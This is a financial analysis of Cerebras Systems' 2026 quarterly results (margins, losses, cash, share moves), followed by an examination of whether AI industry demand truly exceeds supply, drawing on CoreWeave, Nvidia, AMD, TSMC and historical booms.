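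But Cerebras gave those shares to customers placing large orders, which diluted existing shareholders. If OpenAI had negotiated a lower price instead of a warrant, the discount would have reduced core revenue as well. The cost of the warrant should therefore be included when judging whether the orders are good business for shareholders.

A compromise is to exclude the pass-through items and the share-based pay, which the IPO inflated that quarter, but still count the warrants as a discount. This gives a gross profit of $41.0 million on revenue of $165.6 million, a margin of about 25%. An estimate of how much of each dollar of backlog might remain after direct costs should start closer to 25% than to 41%, because RPO is also net of the warrant discount.

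### Whether the margin can reach 60%

Core gross margin fell from 46.5% in the first quarter to 40.6% in the second. Komin said the leaseback had lowered the margin by about five percentage points. That is roughly $10 million on core revenue of $209.9 million, somewhat less than his June warning implied. He expected the margin to be lowest in the third quarter. Cerebras forecast 47% to 49% for the fourth quarter, according to InTickers' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis*, and its long-term target is more than 60%.

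Replacing rented machines with its own should return Cerebras's margin to its level at the start of the year. To raise it much further, Komin is counting on higher prices for fast tokens, cheaper parts as volumes grow, and a twentyfold increase in throughput, the total number of tokens a system produces per second for all its users.

Those gains may add little revenue from the largest contract. OpenAI pays an agreed price per megawatt, so it gets any extra tokens for the same fee unless the contract lets Cerebras share the gain. In August, Needham analyst Quinn Bolton asked whether adding AMD's racks to capacity for OpenAI would bring in extra revenue. Feldman replied that, in general, higher throughput creates opportunities for revenue, but he declined to discuss the terms with OpenAI.

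The cost of the machines also limits the margin. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that the parts for 20,000 machines would cost 45% of the revenue from a $20 billion contract. If Cerebras charged all of that to the contract, its gross margin would be at most 55% before operating costs. With 30,000 machines, the limit would be about 33%. The margin could be higher if Cerebras rented the machines to someone else after OpenAI's term ended, or if the higher-powered CS-4 let it fill the same megawatts with fewer machines. A 60% margin looks more plausible on new contracts, which Cerebras can price at the market rate for fast inference at the time, than on the OpenAI contract that makes up most of the backlog.

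### Operating losses

The two sets of figures differ even more in operating loss than in gross profit. Cerebras reported an operating loss of $477.2 million for the second quarter and a core operating loss of $33.6 million. Share-based pay accounts for $377.0 million of the difference. Private companies often give employees shares that vest only once the company goes public, so a company can record the cost of several years' work in the quarter of its IPO.

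That makes the second quarter exceptional, but share-based pay is not a one-off. The charge was about $10 million in the first quarter, before the IPO, and $155.1 million in the third, after it. The third-quarter charge equals two-thirds of core revenue, a lot to leave out of a measure of profit. Cerebras also spent $417 million in cash in the first half on taxes connected with employees' shares.

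Cerebras also reported an adjusted profit of $29.8 million for the third quarter, which Reuters called a surprise. Analysts had expected an adjusted loss of $38.4 million. The profit probably came from outside the business of selling computing, most likely from interest on the IPO money. Wheatley gives the adjusted operating margin as −14%, a loss of about $32 million, so some $62 million must have come from elsewhere, and $8 billion invested at 3% earns $60 million a quarter. The reported figures show a gap of about the same size, between an operating loss of roughly $224 million and a net loss of roughly $163 million. The adjusted operating margin was better than the −24% Cerebras had forecast, but revenue did not yet cover operating costs.

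### Cash and borrowing

Cerebras's operations used only $47 million of cash in the first half of 2026, because most of the reported loss was share-based pay. The company spent another $549 million on property and equipment. Its IPO brought in $6.2 billion after underwriters' fees, and it raised about $1 billion from OpenAI's loan and another $1 billion from a private share sale that closed in February, according to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter*.

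Cerebras held $8.6 billion in June, but $685 million of that was restricted, so the company could not spend it freely. Buying the parts for all of OpenAI's machines would use up the cash unless customers paid quickly enough to cover the rest of the cost. The $8.6 billion would last about seven years at the first-half rate of spending, but that rate paid for only a small fraction of OpenAI's 750 megawatts.

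Komin argued that Cerebras needs less capital per megawatt than most AI cloud companies because it gets its own machines at cost, while a company that rents out Nvidia processors also pays Nvidia's profit. SemiAnalysis's estimate already includes this advantage, since it counts only the cost of parts. Komin added that Cerebras's largest customer reimburses a significant part of its other spending on data-centre construction. That should help, though he did not say how much the customer pays or how soon.

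Cerebras had not drawn on its $850 million credit line by August. Its main debt was the OpenAI loan. It classed $736 million of the $918 million balance as a current liability, which normally means a debt a company expects to settle, or could have to settle, within a year. If Cerebras repays the loan in computing, it will keep its cash but deliver part of the backlog without receiving new money.

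### How the shares moved

Cerebras sold its shares at $185 in May, and they closed at $311.07 on their first day of trading. The Next Web's *Cerebras doubled its revenue. The stock fell anyway* (2026) reports that they had fallen to $226.72 when the company published its first results as a public company on 23 June. The shares then dropped another 10%, to about $202. Wheatley (2026), in *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report*, attributed this drop to the forecast that core gross margin would shrink to between 36% and 38%. An index of American chip stocks had lost 7.9% the same day, so investors were nervous about the whole industry.

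The shares recovered to 41% above the IPO price by August, then fell more than 18% in premarket trading the day after the second-quarter results. Reuters' *Cerebras slumps as mixed quarterly results test AI growth narrative* (2026) pointed to the lower margin, falling hardware sales and revenue below analysts' estimates, and quoted Morgan Stanley's view that "execution remains the key debate". SiliconANGLE's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems' stock plunges, despite posting solid earnings and guidance* (2026) noted that investors also saw that the backlog had barely grown.

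The apparent revenue miss in the second quarter came partly from comparing different measures of revenue. Newsquawk's *Cerebras (CBRS) Q2 2026 (USD)* compared reported revenue of $180.1 million with an expected $194 million and attributed the shortfall to hardware, which brought in $54.1 million against an expected $73.1 million. But $194 million was also Cerebras's own June forecast, and the company forecasts core revenue. Core revenue was $209.9 million, above that forecast, and included $82.1 million from hardware. The two measures also led to different conclusions in November, when analysts had expected third-quarter revenue of $214.7 million. 24/7 Wall St. reported a narrow miss based on reported revenue, while Wheatley used core revenue and found that Cerebras had comfortably beaten expectations.

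By 12 November the shares had fallen to about $98, 47.2% below the IPO price. They rose by about 17% the next day, which Reuters attributed to the higher forecast and the surprise profit. The forecast was the better reason, because it gave investors new evidence that deliveries were about to speed up. In August, Cerebras had raised its full-year revenue forecast by $25 million, but about $16 million of that was revenue it had already earned by beating its second-quarter forecast. In November it raised the full-year forecast by about $65 million, and roughly three-quarters of that was revenue expected in the final quarter.

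The shares soon lost part of their gain. InTickers gives a price of $108.72 on 15 November, about 11% above the level before the results, and a market value of $26.4 billion. The market value was close to the backlog only by coincidence, because it depends on the profit that investors expect.

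## Testing the claim that supply is the limit

Feldman's remark about data centres is part of an argument he made on 20VC in May that AI does not look like a bubble. In the railway boom of the 1880s and the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, he said, investors built first and trusted that customers would come. He said AI already has the customers, and every supplier has a backlog because builders can't keep up with today's demand.

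A bubble here means a period when investors pay for much more capacity than customers will ever pay to use. Each step of the argument needs its own evidence.

| Step | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Railways and fibre ran ahead of demand | Idle track and cable, bankrupt builders | Builders who also believed they faced a shortage |
| AI is running behind demand | Full data centres and rising rents, even for old chips | Idle chips and falling rents |
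| Every supplier has a backlog | Binding orders from many independent buyers | Orders that buyers can cancel, or that come from the same few buyers |
| So AI is not a bubble | Users who pay enough to cover the full cost | Demand that lasts only while investors cover the losses |

The history is broadly right. After the panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of America's track went into receivership. In 2002 most of the country's long-distance fibre was still unused, and several of the companies that laid it had gone bankrupt.

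But the fibre builders thought demand was keeping up with them. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly thirteenfold a year, while Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year. Better equipment at the ends of the cables also let each fibre carry far more data, so the industry needed less new cable than planned. AI chips are improving quickly too, and Cerebras advertises a fivefold gain from pairing its wafers with GPUs. So far, users have responded to cheaper computing by using more of it, but the fibre boom shows that builders can mistake a temporary shortage for a permanent one.

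### Signs of an industry-wide shortage

The clearest evidence for Feldman's claim comes from the cloud company CoreWeave. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts in August that the company's near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" (Gerut, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*, 2026). CoreWeave's backlog had reached $104.2 billion, more than triple the figure a year earlier, and it had signed about $25 billion more since the quarter ended. By November the backlog was about $132.5 billion (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*, 2026). That is about ten times the revenue CoreWeave expects for 2026, compared with 27 times for Cerebras.

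CoreWeave's prices are better evidence than its backlog, which could be large because its contracts are long. Intrator said that rents for Nvidia's newest chips were "setting new highs" and that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago. Customers who could easily get new chips would not pay more for old ones. Intrator has an interest in describing his market this way, but his account is supported by CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue, which rose 168% to $3.66 billion and beat analysts' estimates.

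Nvidia's sales show how fast supply is growing. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October, up 110% from a year earlier. It expects total revenue to rise from $115.8 billion in that quarter to $130 billion in the next. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company also raised its growth forecast for the fiscal year ending January 2028 from 70% to 75%. If demand still exceeds supply after the largest supplier has doubled its sales in a year, demand must be growing very quickly. But with so much new supply on its way, a modest slowdown in demand could end the shortage.

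Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* describes the $390 billion of commitments that Nvidia disclosed in November as supply commitments, which means they are purchases Nvidia has promised to make rather than orders from its customers. They show that Nvidia expects strong demand and is willing to risk a lot of money on it. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said the supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

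AMD said less about its orders. Its data-centre revenue rose 97% in the third quarter, to $8.5 billion, and it expects total revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, 66% more than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). An analyst asked chief executive Lisa Su whether demand would exceed supply even if AMD could get more components. She replied that demand was strong and that AMD was working with suppliers to get more wafers, packaging and memory, according to Kovar's *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026), but she gave no backlog figure. AMD's customers plan to install about three gigawatts of its systems in 2027, four times OpenAI's whole order from Cerebras.

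### Memory, chip factories and buildings

Memory prices are useful evidence because they also affect buyers who have nothing to do with AI. Feldman told 20VC that some memory prices had risen four- or fivefold. Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make HBM, and he put Micron's gross margin at 80% to 85%, according to Huxiu. He expects the shortage to last for years, because a new memory factory costs about $40 billion and takes five years to build. Cerebras's wafers use no HBM, so he gains from drawing attention to the shortage. But AMD does use it, and Su reported that higher memory and component costs were already hurting PC sales. AMD is planning for PC shipments to fall at least 10% in 2027.

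Large buyers are trying to secure memory well in advance. Nvidia's memory commitments alone had reached $160 billion by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Commitments that large leave less memory for everyone else, so they can make the shortage worse for smaller buyers even if Nvidia needs less than it reserved.

TSMC has the best view of orders for advanced chips, and more to lose than most from misjudging them. On its January 2026 earnings call, chief executive C. C. Wei said that capacity was tight and that TSMC would spend $52 billion to $56 billion on expansion that year, up from about $41 billion in 2025. He admitted he was nervous about whether the demand was real, so he had questioned the large cloud companies directly. He said they had shown him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. TSMC's decision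 to expand despite his doubts is stronger evidence of demand than a supplier simply repeating its customers' orders, but Wei was still relying on what those customers chose to show him.

Wei also said that the cloud companies saw TSMC's chips, not electricity, as the bottleneck, which conflicts with Feldman's emphasis on data centres. The quick deployment of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems conflicts with it too. According to Kerravala, the largest cloud companies put them to work in about a month, half as long as the previous generation took, so they evidently had buildings and power ready. Su also said that AMD and its customers had "good visibility" into the land and power they would need in 2027.

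Feldman's own ranking of the supply chain's constraints varies. On 20VC he put TSMC's factory space first and memory second, while in June, July and December he stressed data centres. The main constraint probably depends on the buyer. The largest cloud companies secured sites years ago and now want chips for them, while Cerebras came late to the cloud business and needs sites for its machines. "The industry cannot build fast enough" is true in both cases, but the data-centre shortage Feldman describes is partly a result of Cerebras's late start.

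Suppliers also disagree about how much local opposition matters. Feldman claimed on 20VC that it had stopped about 40% of approved data centres from being built. Intrator told analysts in August that restrictions would affect where companies build but not how much, and kept CoreWeave's target of eight gigawatts by 2030. Gerut reported that eighteen states had by then imposed or were considering significant restrictions.

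### Orders that disappear when the shortage ends

Shortages encourage customers to order more than they need. A company that needs 100 machines but expects to receive only half of what it orders will order 200. If other customers do the same, orders reach twice the real demand, and the supplier expands to meet them. Once deliveries speed up, each customer takes the machines it needs and cancels the rest. Some customers also place the same order with two suppliers and keep whichever arrives first. In both cases, the backlog peaks shortly before deliveries and cancellations clear it.

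During the internet boom, customers of Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic, faced long waits, and some placed duplicate orders. Cisco bought large amounts of components to keep up. In 2001, after the boom ended, its revenue fell 30% from one quarter to the next, to $4.7 billion, and it wrote off about $2.2 billion of stock it no longer expected to sell.

Nvidia's $390 billion in supply commitments expose it to the same danger on a much larger scale. They equal more than nine months of revenue at the October rate. This comparison exaggerates the risk, because the agreements cover several years and Nvidia may be able to renegotiate some of them. But if orders fell, Nvidia would lose sales while still owing its suppliers.

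Su said AMD knew which data centres its GPUs were going to, which is a good reason to doubt that customers are double ordering. A customer can easily order chips it doesn't need, but it is much less likely to secure an extra building and grid connection to make the order look real. High rents for old chips are also evidence against double ordering, because renters pay for machines they can use now, whereas a duplicate order costs little until delivery. Vera Rubin systems are being installed quickly, so the largest buyers are probably not storing many new chips.

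Feldman himself gave a counterexample in the May interview. He described an AI company that had bought computing capacity from Elon Musk on chips one and a half to two generations old. (20VC's episode notes name the buyer as Anthropic, but Podcast Digest and Huxiu name OpenAI.) Feldman told the story to show that latecomers have to accept second-best equipment, which does suggest a shortage. But he also said that Musk "had them sitting around", so at least one large buyer had more chips than it was using while others were searching for them.

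Double ordering would affect Cerebras differently from Cisco, because OpenAI's take-or-pay contract protects Cerebras from a sudden cancellation. Cerebras would still be exposed to a glut, because if OpenAI has ordered too much computing in total, it might try to resell its spare capacity, which would push down the price Cerebras could charge other customers.

CoreWeave's experience suggests that customers were still willing to wait in late 2025. When CoreWeave's developer fell behind schedule, the affected customer agreed to later delivery and a later end date, so the contract kept its full value (Gerut, 2025, *CoreWeave’s earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue*). A customer that had over-ordered might have used the delay to get out of the contract.

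Feldman partly accepts that a slower buildout is safer. His interviewer, Harry Stebbings, cited the investor Gavin Baker's view that trouble would start if supply could meet all of today's demand at once. Feldman agreed, and compared the delays to the traffic lights that control how quickly cars join a motorway. This is sensible, but it weakens his argument. If the shortage prevents overbuilding, the lack of a glut in 2026 is poor evidence that there won't be one when the buildings open.

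### One customer behind several backlogs

Several suppliers' backlogs can depend on the same customer, so the number of suppliers with backlogs isn't evidence in itself, though Feldman treats it that way. Suppose an AI company signs a $10 billion contract with a cloud provider. The provider orders $6 billion of processors to fulfil it, and the chip maker orders $2 billion of memory. The three suppliers have backlogs totalling $18 billion, but only $10 billion will come from the AI company, and if it doesn't pay, all three orders are at risk.

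An AI company can also sign contracts with several suppliers. OpenAI accounts for about four-fifths of Cerebras's backlog. Contracts with OpenAI, Meta and the French start-up Poolside nearly doubled CoreWeave's backlog in the third quarter of 2025, and OpenAI is one of the five lead customers that Su named for AMD's Helios systems. These are separate obligations, so they can be added together, but OpenAI has to pay them all from the same revenue and the same investors. If it ran short of money, several suppliers would lose part of their backlogs at once.

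This is less worrying for the industry than for Cerebras because the industry has other customers. AMD's lead buyers also include Meta and Microsoft, which earn large profits from advertising and software and can pay for data centres even if AI takes years to make money. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was less than a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre sales, so most of Nvidia's money must come from elsewhere. Some of it still depends indirectly on OpenAI and Anthropic, because cloud companies buy chips to rent to AI developers.

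Some of the money also comes from the suppliers. Nvidia owns nearly 13% of CoreWeave, one of its customers. In August it announced a plan with four investment firms, including Blackstone and BlackRock, to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which implies about $150 billion to customers. According to Podcast Digest, Feldman said on 20VC that Nvidia had "funded and backstopped and over-allocated to" the newer cloud companies, creating a dependence that was "probably not healthy". Yet he counted Nvidia's backlog as evidence of demand in the same interview. Orders that Nvidia helped to finance are weaker evidence of demand than orders from customers spending their own money.

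### Whether users would pay the full price

On the day Cerebras's shares began trading, Feldman told Fortune that demand for AI chips was "not speculative", because OpenAI and Anthropic had "vastly more demand for their offering than they have compute" (Nolan and Goldman, 2026, *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’ as shares double*). People plainly want to use these companies' models, but how much they want to use them depends on the price, and OpenAI was still spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned that autumn. If investors stopped covering the difference, OpenAI would have to charge more or spend less on computing, and some of the demand would disappear.

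OpenAI's losses overstate the subsidy to users because they include research and the training of future models. The company may still earn more from each answer than the answer costs to produce. Feldman would add that the cost of a given amount of computing has always fallen steeply, so a price that loses money in 2026 could be profitable by 2028. Much cheaper computing would help AI companies more than their suppliers. Cerebras would have to charge new customers less, although OpenAI would still owe it the old price for its 750 megawatts.

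CoreWeave shows that a company can be sold out and still lose money. It lost $709 million in the third quarter, when its net interest expense was $846 million, or 23% of revenue. Fast growth explains part of the loss, because a cloud company borrows to buy machines before they earn anything. But the machines age quickly. In August CoreWeave had $46.7 billion of property and equipment, mostly GPUs. An AI glut would leave less of value behind than the overbuilding of railways and fibre did, because those networks remained useful for decades after their first owners failed, while a GPU may be worth little in ten years.

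### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Investors began to take these doubts more seriously in October. CoreWeave's shares fell more than 40% that month as fears of an AI bubble spread, according to trend's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). The PHLX index of chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and the possibility that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

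The last of those worries is about supply, and none is about a lack of customers. Companies' results held up throughout, and Nvidia, CoreWeave and Cerebras all raised their forecasts in November. Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn over many years, so they can fall sharply even when every data centre is full.

The fall in share prices matters more for its effect on the buildout. Yields on some CoreWeave bonds rose above 16%, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026). The parts for OpenAI's machines could cost $13.5 billion, and borrowing that much at that rate would cost about $2.2 billion a year in interest, or at least a third of OpenAI's annual fees. Cerebras has not had to borrow on such terms. But for a company that does, the limit on building is whether anyone will lend the money at a rate the project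 can afford, rather than demand or the supply of chips and electricians.

Intrator replied that CoreWeave would get most of the capital it needs for 2027 from customers' advance payments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. Advance payments are strong evidence of demand, since customers rarely pay early for something they don't expect to use. Money from Nvidia is weaker evidence, because Nvidia gets much of it back in chip sales. The split between these two sources will therefore be a better test of Feldman's claim than another increase in CoreWeave's backlog.

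### How the buildout compares with a war economy

On the July podcast, Calacanis used the phrase "war effort" to describe the scale of the buildout. The White House budget office's historical tables allow a rough check, showing that American spending on national defence rose from less than 2% of GDP in 1940 to about 37% in 1944.

No official statistic separates out investment in AI, so the 2026 figure is an estimate. In February, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were planning capital spending of about $650 billion for the year. That includes some warehouses and offices, and some data centres abroad, but leaves out companies such as CoreWeave and Oracle. Another estimate is twice Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales, assuming that buildings, power and other equipment cost about as much as the products Nvidia sells. American GDP in 2026 is roughly $32 trillion.

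| Spending | Amount per year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| National defence, 1944 | $79 billion | About 37% |
| Capital spending planned by four large technology companies, 2026 | About $650 billion | 2.0% |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales, at the October 2026 rate | $430 billion | 1.3% |
| Twice Nvidia's data-centre sales | $861 billion | 2.7% |

The war effort was therefore about 14 to 18 times as large relative to the economy. Matching it would take nearly $12 trillion a year. The buildout is huge for a few private companies, but it has not reorganised the American economy as the war did.

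The comparison works better for how scarce goods are allocated. In 1942 the government stopped the production of civilian cars and began deciding which factories got steel, copper and aluminium. Nobody has that power over memory chips in 2026, but rising prices have a similar effect. AI companies can pay more than PC makers, so memory goes to data centres and fewer people buy computers. Suppliers also do some rationing. If Feldman is right that Nvidia gave the newer cloud companies more than their share of chips, Nvidia was deciding who could expand, with its own commercial interests in mind.

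Advance orders are another similarity between the chip shortage and wartime aircraft production. The wartime government ordered aircraft that manufacturers had no factories to build, and paid for many of the factories. OpenAI's loan to Cerebras and the advance payments to CoreWeave serve the same purpose. *All-In Pod* (Podcast Alpha, 2026) treats large cloud companies' orders for chips still in production as a sign that demand exceeds what the industry can build. That may be right, but suppliers would also see early orders if customers were over-ordering to protect their place in the queue.

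The wartime government could pay for its orders with taxes and cheap borrowing, and it didn't need the orders to make a profit. AI companies have to earn the money or raise it from investors. Yet even the government cancelled billions of dollars of contracts within days of Japan's surrender in August 1945, although the shortages of 1944 had been real and factories had been running at full capacity.
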